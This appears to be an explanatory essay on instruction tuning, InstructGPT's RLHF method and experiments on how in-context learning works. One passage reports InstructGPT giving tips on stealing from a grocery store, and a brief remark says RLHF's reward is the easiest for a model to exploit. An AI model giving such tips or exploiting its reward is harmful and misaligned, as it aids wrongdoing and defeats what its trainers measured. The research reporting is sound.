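Longpre and colleagues tuned 3-billion-parameter T5 models on variations of the mixture. The model tuned on the full mixture scored 50.3% on MMLU without demonstrations. Removing the reversed tasks, such as writing a question for a given answer, lowered the score to 41.7%. Removing the prompts with demonstrations lowered it to 47.3%, even though the test had none. The researchers had expected training with demonstrations to reduce zero-shot performance, but it improved performance without them, and training without demonstrations improved performance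 with them.

They also found that MMLU scores kept rising up to the full 1,836 tasks for all but the smallest model. Scores on tasks in the mixture peaked at around 200 tasks and then fell slightly. But the number of tasks is a crude measure of a collection's value. The same T5 model scored 35.6% after tuning on Super-NaturalInstructions, compared with 46.1% on an expanded version of T0's much smaller collection.

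Performance after tuning still depended on the base model too. *OPT-IML* (2022) reports that tuning on about 2,000 tasks improved left-to-right models with 30 and 175 billion parameters on four sets of tests. But the larger model scored 49.1% on MMLU, slightly less than the T5 model with 3 billion parameters.

### Instructions written by a model

All these collections relied mostly on datasets that researchers had built to test language processing, whose tasks people rarely ask for in everyday use. Writing new tasks by hand is slow, since someone has to think of each task and know how to do it. *Self-Instruct* (2022) describes a way to have a base model write them.

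The process starts with 175 tasks written by people. The model sees some of them and writes new instructions, along with answers and, where needed, inputs. A request for an essay about school safety, for example, needs no separate input. A program removes poor or repetitive tasks and adds the rest to the pool, and the cycle repeats. Finally, the researchers fine-tune the model on the examples it wrote, which numbered about 82,000 for GPT-3.

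The model learns from answers it generated itself, so some will be wrong, and the only outside source of facts in the process is the first 175 tasks. Any improvement must therefore come largely from practice at responding to instructions. Alpaca, a 2023 model from Stanford, used the method with answers from a different model. *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (2023) notes that they came from text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model that could already follow instructions. Alpaca could therefore learn things from these answers that its base model would have got wrong.

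### How new is an unseen task?

In these studies, "unseen" means only that a task was left out of the tuning data. *The Right Time Matters* (2024) formally defines a model as successful if it scores above a chosen threshold on such tasks. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024) gives the example of a model tuned only on poetry and tested on recipes, which will have appeared often in its pretraining data.

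Webson and colleagues suspect that much of zero-shot performance comes from direct practice during pretraining. For example, a model pretrained on websites that list trivia questions with their answers has practised answering factual questions. Some later base models may even have had instruction data mixed into their pretraining text. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* therefore includes OLMo-7B, whose developers did not intentionally add any, alongside Llama-2-7B, which comes with no such assurance.

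Wei and colleagues searched LaMDA-PT's pretraining data for test questions and found no sign that copies had substantially raised FLAN's scores. Because they looked for matching runs of about 13 words, they could find a copied question but not a page that taught the same kind of task with different examples.

This doesn't undermine the main result, because FLAN and LaMDA-PT had the same pretraining, which can't by itself explain why FLAN did better. It is still unclear whether tuning gave the model a new ability or made an existing one easier to use.

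Test tasks also vary in how closely they resemble the tuning data. Mishra and colleagues tested this with question-writing tasks. When they held out only one such task, BART scored 56 on it with instructions and 20 without. When they held out every question-writing task, it scored 17 with instructions and 6 without on the whole group. The test tasks were different, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but the gain from instructions was much smaller when the model had not been tuned on similar tasks. *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* (2025) tests these cases separately, using some tasks from the tuning data, others from the same clusters, and one from a cluster left out entirely.

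*Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models* (2023) compared instructions that models had seen during tuning with new ones, some of them written by graduate students. On average, models did better with an instruction from tuning that described the *wrong* task, but called for the same format of answer, than with a correct instruction in unfamiliar words. The models had apparently learned to associate particular phrases with particular kinds of output, so a low score on a held-out task may partly reflect unfamiliar wording.

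## What did InstructGPT add by training on human feedback?

FLAN and T0 were trained on academic datasets, while OpenAI could also draw tasks from the prompts that customers sent to GPT-3 through its API. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used such prompts and the judgements of about 40 paid labellers to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT.

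InstructGPT used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). This method trains a model to produce outputs that score highly with a second model, which is trained to predict which outputs people prefer. Researchers had first used it on simulated robots and Atari games, and later to improve summaries.

### Predicting a page or following a request

Ouyang and colleagues call the language modelling objective "misaligned" because it trained GPT-3 to predict the next token of a web page, while users want the model to "follow the user's instructions helpfully and safely". They argue that making a model bigger doesn't in itself fix this problem.

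OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) announced the InstructGPT models. It gives an example in which GPT-3 and InstructGPT were each asked to explain the moon landing to a 6-year-old in a few sentences. GPT-3 wrote more requests of the same kind, beginning with "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old." InstructGPT's answer began "People went to the moon". GPT-3's output is a sensible prediction, since a request like that on a web page could easily come from a list of exercises.

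### Demonstrations, rankings and rewards

OpenAI took the customers' prompts from its Playground, a web page for trying out models, where users were warned that their prompts could be used for training. At first few prompts were suitable, because people rarely gave GPT-3 plain instructions. The labellers therefore wrote many themselves, and OpenAI used these to train an early version of InstructGPT, which customers could then instruct.

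| Step | Training prompts | Written by labellers | From customers | What labellers added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 12,725 | 11,295 | 1,430 | A good response to each prompt |
| Reward model | 33,207 | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 responses |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

The first step was ordinary fine-tuning on the labellers' responses. The 12,725 training examples covered a smaller number of distinct tasks, because the researchers made several examples from some instructions by putting different demonstrations in the prompt.

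In the second step, the labellers ranked responses written by the models. Ranking has an advantage over writing, since a person can often tell which of two stories is better without being able to write a good one. The researchers then trained a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a single number r(x, y). For each pair of responses in a ranking, the loss is

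loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

where y_w is the response the labeller preferred and y_l is the other one. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns the difference between the scores into a probability that the labeller prefers the first response.

Suppose the prompt asks for a story about a frog, and the reward model gives story A a score of 1.5 and story B a score of 0.5. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that the labeller prefers A is σ(1) ≈ 0.73. If the labeller did prefer A, the loss is −log 0.73 ≈ 0.31. If the labeller preferred B, the loss is −log 0.27 ≈ 1.31, and training makes a larger adjustment, this time raising B's score relative to A's.

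A ranking of nine responses contains 36 such pairs, and the researchers averaged the loss over all of them. In a check with separate groups of labellers, reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by the labellers whose data they were trained on. The labellers agreed with each other about as often (72.6%), so a better reward model would probably have helped little without more consistent labels.

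In the third step, the model writes responses to new prompts and the reward model scores them. An algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) then changes the weights in small steps, so that responses that score better than expected become more probable. The full version of the method, PPO-ptx, maximises

E[ r(x, y) − β log( π_RL(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x) ) ] + γ E[ log π_RL(x′) ]

The first average is over customers' prompts x and the model's own responses y. π_RL(y | x) is the probability that the model being trained gives to the response, and π_SFT(y | x) is the probability that the model gave to it after supervised fine-tuning. The second average is over passages x′ from GPT-3's pretraining data.

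The term with β penalises the model for moving away from its starting point. OpenAI set β to 0.02. Suppose a response scores 1.5, but training has made each of its 50 tokens twice as probable as before. The logarithm of the ratio is 50 × log 2 ≈ 34.7, so the penalty is 0.02 × 34.7 ≈ 0.69 and the response is worth about 0.81. A response that scores 1.0 and is no more probable than before is worth more.

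Without this penalty, the model may produce odd text that scores highly but that people dislike, because the reward model was trained on only a limited set of responses. In OpenAI's tests, labellers gave poor ratings both when β was 0 and when it was 2, a value that kept the model too close to its starting point.

The last term is ordinary language modelling. It rewards the model for still predicting its pretraining text well, with a weight of γ = 27.8. Ouyang and colleagues also trained models without this term and called them PPO models. "InstructGPT" on its own usually means the version trained with the term.

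Training the largest InstructGPT model with reinforcement learning took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. OpenAI suggested that such a small amount of training mostly "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had. This was an early form of what researchers later called the superficial alignment hypothesis.

### What the labellers preferred

The main test used prompts from customers whose data was not in the training set. Labellers preferred responses from the largest InstructGPT model, with 175 billion parameters, over GPT-3's responses 85% of the time. This fell to 71% when GPT-3 was given a few-shot prompt that encouraged it to follow instructions. Two of the researchers had each spent an hour looking for such a prompt, and they used the one with the highest reward-model score.

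The labellers also preferred an InstructGPT with only 1.3 billion parameters to the full GPT-3. This is the paper's best-known result, but the small model was still much weaker at many tasks. Without demonstrations, it scored 55.2% on HellaSwag, the test of choosing an ending, while GPT-3 scored 78.1%. Its French-to-English translations scored 25.8 BLEU, compared with 38.9 for GPT-3. So the labellers' preference mainly shows that customers couldn't get at much of GPT-3's ability just by asking.

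Reinforcement learning improved on supervised fine-tuning alone. Labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT in 73% of comparisons with a model of the same size fine-tuned only on demonstrations.

The results were similar on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, even though those prompts seldom looked like instructions. Customers had written the other test prompts for an earlier version of InstructGPT, so those prompts could have favoured it.

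On tasks such as summarising a document, where the answer should use only what the prompt contains, InstructGPT also made up information less often than GPT-3, in 21% of responses compared with 41%. On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack, it gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. Human feedback rewards the model for avoiding misconceptions that are common on web pages. However, the smallest InstructGPT did slightly worse on TruthfulQA than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

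It still made plenty of mistakes. When the researchers asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT offered several theories.

Whether InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3 depended on the instruction. When the prompt asked for a respectful continuation, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs. Without that request there was no real difference, and when the prompt asked for biased and offensive language, InstructGPT was more toxic. You would expect these results from a model that has become better at following instructions.

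InstructGPT did not improve significantly on GPT-3 in two tests of social bias. The tests compare the probabilities a model gives to paired sentences, for example one in which a mechanic is "he" and one in which the mechanic is "she". A model with no preference has the maximum entropy of 1 bit. On one of the tests, GPT-3 averaged 0.735 and InstructGPT 0.737. Asking InstructGPT to be respectful lowered its entropy to 0.696, which counts as more bias. The measure is a bit crude, though, because it records how strongly a model prefers one sentence but not whether that sentence is the stereotyped one.

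### Losses on benchmarks

Training on customers' prompts made GPT-3 worse at several standard tests. Ouyang and colleagues call such a loss an "alignment tax" and worried that developers would avoid methods with a high one. The table gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter models without added demonstrations. SQuADv2 has questions about a passage, including some that the passage doesn't answer. DROP's questions require steps such as counting or comparing numbers.

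| Test | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO-ptx (InstructGPT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (F1) | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP (F1) | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 38.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| HellaSwag (accuracy, %) | 78.1 | 74.3 | 80.7 |

(The SQuADv2 prompts could include earlier questions and answers about the same passage, so they are not all zero-shot in the strictest sense.)

Mixing in pretraining data reversed most of the decline in performance on SQuADv2 and translation, and labellers liked the responses about as much as before. A stronger penalty for moving away from the original model did not work as well. Raising the penalty's coefficient, β, to 100 times its normal value in the smallest model still did not fully restore scores on SQuADv2 and DROP. This suggests that limiting how far the model moves is not a good substitute for continuing to train it on its old data.

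The largest zero-shot loss appears to be on DROP, where InstructGPT's score stayed at little more than half of GPT-3's. When the prompt included demonstrations, InstructGPT scored 33.3 and GPT-3 scored 35.3, so most of the zero-shot gap can't be a loss of reading ability. The gap may come from InstructGPT answering in full sentences, which lowers F1 when the reference answer is only a few words long. In translation, however, InstructGPT was still about 3 BLEU behind with 15 demonstrations.

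Some scores rose. On RTE, a test of whether a conclusion follows from a passage, accuracy went from 56.3% to 66.8% without demonstrations.

### Comparison with FLAN and T0

OpenAI also fine-tuned the full GPT-3 separately on the FLAN and T0 training data, using about a million examples from each. Labellers rated both models higher than plain GPT-3, but only about as high as GPT-3 with the few-shot prompt. In direct comparisons, they preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN version 78% of the time and to the T0 version 79% of the time.

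In those comparisons, InstructGPT differed in both its training data and its use of reinforcement learning. The model trained only on labellers' demonstrations had no reinforcement learning and only about 13,000 prompts, yet the FLAN version beat it just 29.8% of the time and the T0 version 26.8%. The choice of tasks must therefore account for much of the difference.

Ouyang and colleagues attribute InstructGPT's advantage over models tuned on academic datasets to what customers asked for. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of customers' prompts, while classification and question answering made up about 18%. Academic datasets favour classification and question answering because a program can easily score a label or a short answer. A model tuned on them sees few examples of tasks like writing an advertisement or suggesting ways to regain enthusiasm for a career.

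I think this explanation is mostly right in substance, but OpenAI had the home advantage.

InstructGPT was trained on the same kind of prompts used in the test, and the researchers chose the best FLAN and T0 versions by their reward-model scores. The models might well have ranked differently on a test made of classification tasks. Still, InstructGPT's scores fell on several benchmarks while it handled customers' requests much better, so a benchmark average can be a poor predictor of how useful people will find a model.

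### Code and other languages

At least 96% of the training data was in English, and very little of it concerned code, but InstructGPT still followed some instructions in both French and code. When asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, GPT-3 wrote three more story prompts in French, while InstructGPT wrote the story. When asked what a list in a short program was for, GPT-3 produced four multiple-choice options, and InstructGPT gave a nearly correct explanation.

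If this holds generally, it matters a lot, because nobody can pay people to demonstrate every task in every language. GPT-3's pretraining data already included French and code, so only the tendency to answer requests had to carry over from the tuning.

The evidence for it was thin, however. Ouyang and colleagues picked the prompts to illustrate the behaviour and did not measure how often it occurred. GPT-3 also answered the question about the program correctly about half the time. In a Swedish version of the frog request, InstructGPT wrote the story mostly in English. The tuning data also included small numbers of prompts in at least 20 languages besides English, including French and Swedish.

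### Whose preferences?

A small group of people made the comparisons used to train the reward model. Of the 19 labellers who answered a survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and about three quarters were under 35. To save money, OpenAI usually had only one person label each comparison, although labellers who judged the same comparison disagreed more than a quarter of the time.

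Labellers who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT's outputs about as often as those who had. Reward models predicted the choices of labellers whose data was left out of training 69.6% of the time, slightly less often than for labellers whose data was included. This is good evidence that the model hadn't just learned the quirks of 40 people. But OpenAI recruited both groups through the same companies, so we can't infer much about the preferences of people with very different backgrounds.

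The labellers were also following OpenAI's instructions, some of which visibly affected the model's answers. The researchers had told the labellers to reward humility about uncertain facts, and they suspect this is why InstructGPT, when asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, replied that there was no way to predict it accurately.

During training, labellers prioritised helpfulness to the user over truthfulness and harmlessness, but in the final evaluation they put truthfulness and harmlessness first. As a result, InstructGPT gave tips when asked how to steal from a grocery store. GPT-3 only listed more questions, which was less harmful, though not by design.

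Customers also shaped the model, because they supplied most of the prompts. For most of the project, OpenAI chose these customers from a waitlist that had started with its own employees. The labellers saw only the prompt and had to guess what the customer wanted. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge all this, and claim only to have aligned a model with one group of people for one application.

### From InstructGPT to ChatGPT and after

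In January 2022, OpenAI made InstructGPT models the default in its API, though it trained the deployed versions slightly differently. According to Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?*, text-davinci-002, which Kojima and colleagues used in their step-by-step experiments, was fine-tuned only by supervised learning, on human demonstrations and highly rated model outputs. Its successor, text-davinci-003, used PPO with a reward model. The Decoder quotes Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, as saying that this newer model got higher preference ratings "without being fundamentally more capable" than its base model.

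ChatGPT followed in November 2022. OpenAI (2022) described it as a sibling of InstructGPT, trained by the same methods from a newer base model. The main change was in the data, for which trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant. OpenAI combined these with the InstructGPT data, which it converted to dialogue. This let users ask follow-up questions instead of fitting everything into one prompt.

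ChatGPT also had some of InstructGPT's weaknesses. OpenAI blamed its wordiness partly on trainers who preferred longer answers that looked more comprehensive. OpenAI also said false answers were hard to fix because reinforcement learning had "no source of truth". A reward model learns which answers people like, and people can like a wrong answer if it is convincing.

For mathematics and code, developers now often replace the reward model with an automatic check. This method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and *DéjàQ* (2026), a paper on generating training problems, gives its objective. The objective has the reward and penalty terms of InstructGPT's objective but not the pretraining term, and the reward is 1 if the answer passes the check and 0 if it fails. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes RLHF as now one part of post-training,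 alongside instruction tuning and these verifiable rewards.

Newer methods also have to deal with trade-offs between abilities. Lambert and Timbers (2026), in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, report that combining mathematics, coding and tool use in one reinforcement learning run eventually improves some of these abilities while weakening others. Several developers now train a separate specialist model for each area. They then have a single general model write its own responses and train it to match the relevant specialist's probabilities for each token.

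Other developers still train one model in stages. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon model trained with supervised fine-tuning on 9 million examples, then six stages of reinforcement learning for particular skills, and finally RLHF. The team put RLHF last because its reward is the easiest for a model to exploit. RLHF raised the model's win rate on a creative writing test from 38.6% to 53.0%. Amazon commissioned no new human labels for any stage, and many of the 9 million examples contain responses written by other models. Human preferences may now reach a model only through earlier models and public datasets, which makes it harder to tell whose preferences they are.

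## Does a prompt teach a task or identify one the model already knows?

OpenAI suspected that human feedback had mostly brought out abilities GPT-3 already had. Brown and colleagues at OpenAI had raised a similar doubt about prompts in 2020. They listed as one of GPT-3's limitations that they were uncertain whether a few-shot prompt makes the model learn a task "from scratch" or whether the model "simply recognizes and identifies tasks that it has learned during training".

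Brown and colleagues described a spectrum between recognising a known task and learning a new one. At one end, the training text contains demonstrations just like those in the prompt. Further along, the model recognises a task it has met in another format, or adapts to a particular style of a general task such as question answering. At the other end, it learns an entirely new skill. They expected GPT-3's position to vary from task to task. They thought translation must come from pretraining, while unscrambling words and defining invented words seemed especially likely to involve learning something new. They added that it isn't clear how much people learn from scratch either.

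Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) named the two possibilities in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*. In task recognition, the model uses the demonstrations to identify a task and then applies what it learned in pretraining. In task learning, it uses the demonstrations to learn a mapping from inputs to outputs that it did not learn in pretraining.

Experiments can test whether a prompt teaches a task or identifies one the model already knows. If it only identifies the task, the examples need to show what the inputs look like and which labels are possible, but it shouldn't matter which label goes with which input. In that case, a user would gain little from checking that the examples are labelled correctly, and no number of examples would get the model to do a new task.

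### Inferring the task by Bayes' rule

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, worked out how recognition could arise from predicting text. In their example, a prompt consists of "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", and GPT-3's most probable continuation is "Polish". Short biographies on the web often give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. To predict such a page well, a model has to infer from the first few sentences what kind of page it is. Xie and colleagues call this hidden property of a document its concept, and argue that a prompt sets off the same inference:

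p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | c, prompt) × p(c | prompt)

The sum runs over all concepts c (it is an integral if they vary continuously). The weight on each concept comes from Bayes' rule:

p(c | prompt) ∝ p(prompt | c) × p(c)

Here p(c) is the prior, which reflects how common the concept c is in the pretraining documents, and p(prompt | c) is the probability of seeing this prompt in a document with that concept.

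Suppose "give the nationality" has a prior probability of 0.1, and each demonstration is four times as likely under this concept as under the alternatives. The odds start at 1 to 9. Three demonstrations multiply the odds by 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, giving 64 to 9, or a probability of about 0.88. Suppose also that the model gives "Polish" a probability of 0.9 under the nationality concept and 0.05 otherwise.

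| Demonstrations | Probability of the nationality concept | Probability of "Polish" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.80 |

The right answer becomes almost six times as probable, although the model's knowledge of Marie Curie stays the same. But if the intended concept has a prior of zero, its probability stays at zero after any number of demonstrations, so the theory in its simplest form covers only recognition.

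Xie and colleagues prove that this works under certain assumptions. The model must have learned the pretraining distribution perfectly, each document must come from a single concept, and the task in the prompt must be one of the pretraining concepts. Each concept sets the probabilities of a hidden Markov model, which moves between hidden states and emits a token from each.

The demonstrations must also distinguish that concept clearly from the others, because a prompt joins pieces of text that rarely follow one another in ordinary documents. Few biographies, for example, go straight from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". If the evidence inside each demonstration outweighs the confusion from these joins, the model's error falls to the lowest possible level as the number of demonstrations grows. Longer demonstrations help because the inputs, as well as the labels, provide evidence.

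To test the theory, Xie and colleagues trained small networks on GINC, an artificial dataset they generated with five concepts and 1,000 documents totalling about 10 million tokens. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the demonstrations and, much as with GPT-3, depended on their order. On one version of the dataset, a 16-layer Transformer got 85% of answers right with 64 demonstrations, compared with 60% for a 4-layer one.

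Demonstrations did not help a network trained on documents from just one concept, or one trained on random sequences. They also failed when the prompt used a concept absent from the training data, as the theory would predict. This is good evidence that ordinary next-token training can produce task recognition, but much weaker evidence that large language models can only recognise tasks, because training on just five concepts does little to encourage a network to learn anything more general than how to tell them apart.

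Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested a simpler Bayesian account on larger models. If each demonstration adds evidence to the log odds of the demonstrated behaviour, the probability of that behaviour should follow an S-shaped curve as demonstrations accumulate. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 demonstrations of answering yes/no questions as someone with a particular personality would. The fitted curves predicted the model's probabilities on held-out data with an average correlation of 0.98.

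In these fits, later demonstrations add less evidence than earlier ones, so the constant factor of four in the example above is too simple. The close fit also doesn't show that the model applies Bayes' rule internally, since other processes could produce an S-shaped curve.

### Random labels

The most direct experiments tamper with the labels. Suppose the task is to classify film reviews:

| Labels in the demonstrations | On a positive review | On a negative review | What the prompt tests |
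|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | positive | negative | Recognition and learning together |
| Random | either one, by chance | either one, by chance | Recognition |
| Abstract | foo | bar | Learning, without help from the labels' meaning |
| Flipped | negative | positive | Learning that contradicts the labels' meaning |

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) replaced the correct labels in the demonstrations with random ones. They tested six models, with 774 million to 175 billion parameters, on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, using 16 demonstrations per prompt and two ways of scoring the answers. The random labels usually lowered scores by only 0 to 5 points, with an average loss of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice.

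GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, did better with demonstrations than without them even when every answer in the prompt was wrong. On multiple-choice questions, it kept 97% of the benefit of demonstrations with correct answers. In classification, its score was nearly 10% lower than with correct answers.

Min and colleagues then changed other parts of the demonstrations to find out what was helping. Replacing the inputs with sentences from an unrelated text collection usually lowered performance by 3 to 16 points. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points under the ordinary scoring method. Most or all of the benefit disappeared when they listed only the inputs or only the labels, which removed the question-and-answer format.

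The Bayesian account can explain why wrong labels do so little harm. Suppose a demonstration's text and layout are 20 times as likely under sentiment classification as under the alternatives, but its wrong label is only one-fifth as likely. Together, they still favour sentiment classification by 4 to 1.

Min and colleagues concluded that models do not learn new tasks from a prompt if learning means capturing the link between inputs and labels. They accepted that models learn in a broader sense, because they adapt to the kind of input, the possible labels and the format. Their results also suggest that ordinary zero-shot scores understate what a model can do. Someone with unlabelled film reviews could attach random labels to them and get nearly the same benefit as from a few-shot prompt with correct labels.

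But the averages hide some large losses. On a dataset of financial news, random labels lowered GPT-J's score by nearly 14 points.

### Abstract and flipped labels

If models only recognised tasks, they should do badly when the labels have no meaning. Pan and colleagues tested this on 16 classification datasets with models from three families, ranging from 350 million parameters to the full GPT-3. In the abstract setting, they removed the task's description from the prompt and used numbers, letters or symbols as labels. They reassigned the labels for every prompt because even "0" suggested a negative answer.

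With random but meaningful labels, accuracy was above chance for even the smallest models and stayed roughly flat as models got bigger or prompts got longer. With abstract labels, accuracy was poor for small models but rose steeply with model size and the number of demonstrations. At 16 demonstrations, GPT-3 and OPT-66B did about as well with abstract labels as with correct, meaningful ones. This rise was less steep for natural language inference than for sentiment.

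This suggests that large models can both identify a task they already know and learn a new one from the prompt, and that the balance shifts as models grow. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, report that the two abilities compete during pretraining, so a model can improve at one without improving at the other.

Flipped labels are a tougher test because the model has to go against the ordinary meaning of the words. *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (Jerry Wei et al., 2023) used 16 demonstrations per class. It scored answers against the original labels, so an accuracy well below 50% means the model followed the flipped ones. Accuracy for text-davinci-002, OpenAI's instruction-tuned model, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, while the original GPT-3 models fell only to about chance. If text-davinci-002 had reversed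 every answer it gave with the original labels, it would have scored 9.7%, so it still sometimes used the words' ordinary meaning.

Accuracy for PaLM, Google's base model, fell as low as 31%, but no version of Flan-PaLM, its instruction-tuned counterpart, went below chance. Instruction tuning did help with abstract labels. At 8 billion parameters, Flan-PaLM beat PaLM by 9.6 points when the labels were "foo" and "bar". Tuning on instructions with ordinary labels seems to make a model better at using new labels but more attached to the meaning of familiar ones. (OpenAI had not published text-davinci-002's size or its exact base model, so its strong response to flipped labels can't separate the effect of size from that of training.)

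The largest models could also use abstract labels on some harder tasks. On RTE, an inference test, PaLM was near chance with 8 and 62 billion parameters but well above it with 540 billion. Large enough models could also learn to classify lists of numbers by a linear rule, which compares a weighted sum of the numbers with a threshold.

Small models can follow flipped labels to some extent. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. On film reviews, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct got 92.5% right with eight correct demonstrations and 47.4% with eight flipped ones, scored against the original labels. The flipped labels affected its answers, but not enough to reverse them consistently. A single flipped demonstration lowered accuracy on sentiment tasks by only 5 to 10 points, so more than eight flipped demonstrations might well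 have had a larger effect.

*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that even models with a little over a billion parameters matched the flipped labels more often as they saw more demonstrations. A model that starts out using the labels' usual meanings gets most of these questions wrong, so it can improve a lot without mastering the new rule. Still, the finding counts against a sharp size threshold for following flipped labels.

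### Why the experiments seem to disagree

In *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023) rejected Min and colleagues' claim that models do not use the link between inputs and labels. They repeated the random-label experiment on nine tasks, using open models with up to 70 billion parameters, and measured both accuracy and the log probability a model gave the right label.

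The choice of measure makes a big difference. For LLaMA-2-70B on film reviews, random labels lowered the average log-probability of the right label by 0.51, so the right label typically became about 60% as probable as before. A probability of 0.95 would fall to 0.57, but accuracy would not change, because the right label would still be the model's top choice.

Min and colleagues used 16 demonstrations, while Kossen and colleagues added examples until they filled the context window and found that random labels did more damage in longer prompts. Only one of Min's models, GPT-3, had more than 20 billion parameters, and they could afford to test it on just six datasets. LLaMA-2-70B did worse with random labels on every task Kossen and colleagues tried. Some of Min's models may have performed close to chance even with correct labels, in which case random labels could hardly make them worse.

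Pan and colleagues' results fit this explanation. The accuracy gap between correct and random labels was small for small models and short prompts, but it grew with model size and prompt length. Min's experiment therefore seems sound for the accuracy of smaller models given a modest number of demonstrations, but its conclusion was too broad.

The dispute about flipped labels depends partly on what it means to override pretraining. Jerry Wei and colleagues counted a model as successful if its accuracy on the original labels fell below 50%. Kossen and colleagues also found that models could follow flipped labels much better than chance, but the models stayed less certain of their answers than with ordinary labels. The improvement levelled off before this gap closed, and no more examples fit in the context window. Telling the models that the labels were flipped helped at first but eventually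 made no difference. So both studies found that demonstrations can change a model's choice while its pretrained preference still has some effect.

The simple Bayesian account doesn't predict a permanent gap. A low prior for flipped labels would make learning slow, but enough demonstrations should overcome any prior above zero. Kossen and colleagues also found that models give more weight to recent examples, which the simple account doesn't allow. When a prompt switched between ordinary and flipped labels halfway through, in either direction, the model favoured the kind that came second, even though the prompt contained equal numbers of each.

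Kossen and colleagues' best evidence for learning came from a task that could not have been in the training data. They had models identify who wrote each message in a private conversation between two of the researchers. All the models except a small instruction-tuned one did better than guessing, and larger models did better than smaller ones. The training data presumably covered the general idea of identifying authors, but the models had to learn these two people's writing habits from the prompt.

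### Copying one example or combining several

A model that beats chance with new labels may have worked out the rule, or it may have found the most similar demonstration and reused its label. The two methods give the same answer on most tests, so accuracy can't distinguish them.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, designed a task on which they give different answers. In one example, the prompt shows that small things take the ending "-il", big things "-or", single things "-um" and several things "-nak". It then gives three of the four combinations:

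- small one: gib-il-um
- small many: vok-il-nak
- big one: zud-or-um

The model has to produce the "big many" form of the new word "wug". Combining the endings gives "wug-or-nak", but copying the pattern of the "big one" example gives "wug-or-um". The words and endings change with every prompt, so the model can't have memorised them.

Yang and colleagues tested 17 models with up to 13 billion parameters. They compared the probabilities of the copied and correct answers, checked how often the correct one ranked first among all four combinations, and had the models write the answer without any options. The table shows six of the models, from three openly available families.

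| Model | Share of probability on the copied answer (of the two) | Correct answer ranks first | Model writes the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 86% | 1% | 0% |
| Pythia 12B | 80% | 7% | 3% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 50% | 34% | 6% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 21% | 69% | 30% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 9% | 86% | 43% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0% | 100% | 93% |

Six of the 17 models gave at least 70% of this probability to the copied answer, eight gave it at most 30%, and three were in between. OLMo-2 7B and Qwen3 1.7B scored low in the last column mainly because they stopped after one ending instead of writing the full form, not because they copied.

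Yang and colleagues say the division is not a matter of size, since Pythia 12B copies and Qwen3 1.7B combines. That is true across families, but size matters a lot within some of them. Across the four Qwen2.5 models, in order of size from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the copied answer's share was 86%, 49%, 10% and 2%. In the Pythia family, it stayed between 73% and 91% at every size. Combining plausibly requires both suitable training and enough capacity.

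Copying can also hide a model's ability to use the rest of the prompt. With the full prompt, Pythia 2.8B favoured the copied answer by roughly 7 to 1. When Yang and colleagues deleted the "big one" type of example, it favoured the correct answer by about 4 to 1. The nearest example had led the model to copy, even though the other lines supported the correct answer.

Using new labels and combining definitions also seem to be partly separate abilities. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.7-billion-parameter model on exercises that define a term and then ask about it. Its accuracy with made-up labels rose by 17.6 points on a question-classification test, but its answers to the word-ending puzzle hardly changed.

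### Which tasks fit each account

Task recognition best explains performance on tasks where the prompt can't contain the information needed for the answer, such as translation and the factual questions in WebQuestions. It also accounts for most of the benefit smaller models get from demonstrations in everyday classification, where accuracy barely depends on whether the labels are right.

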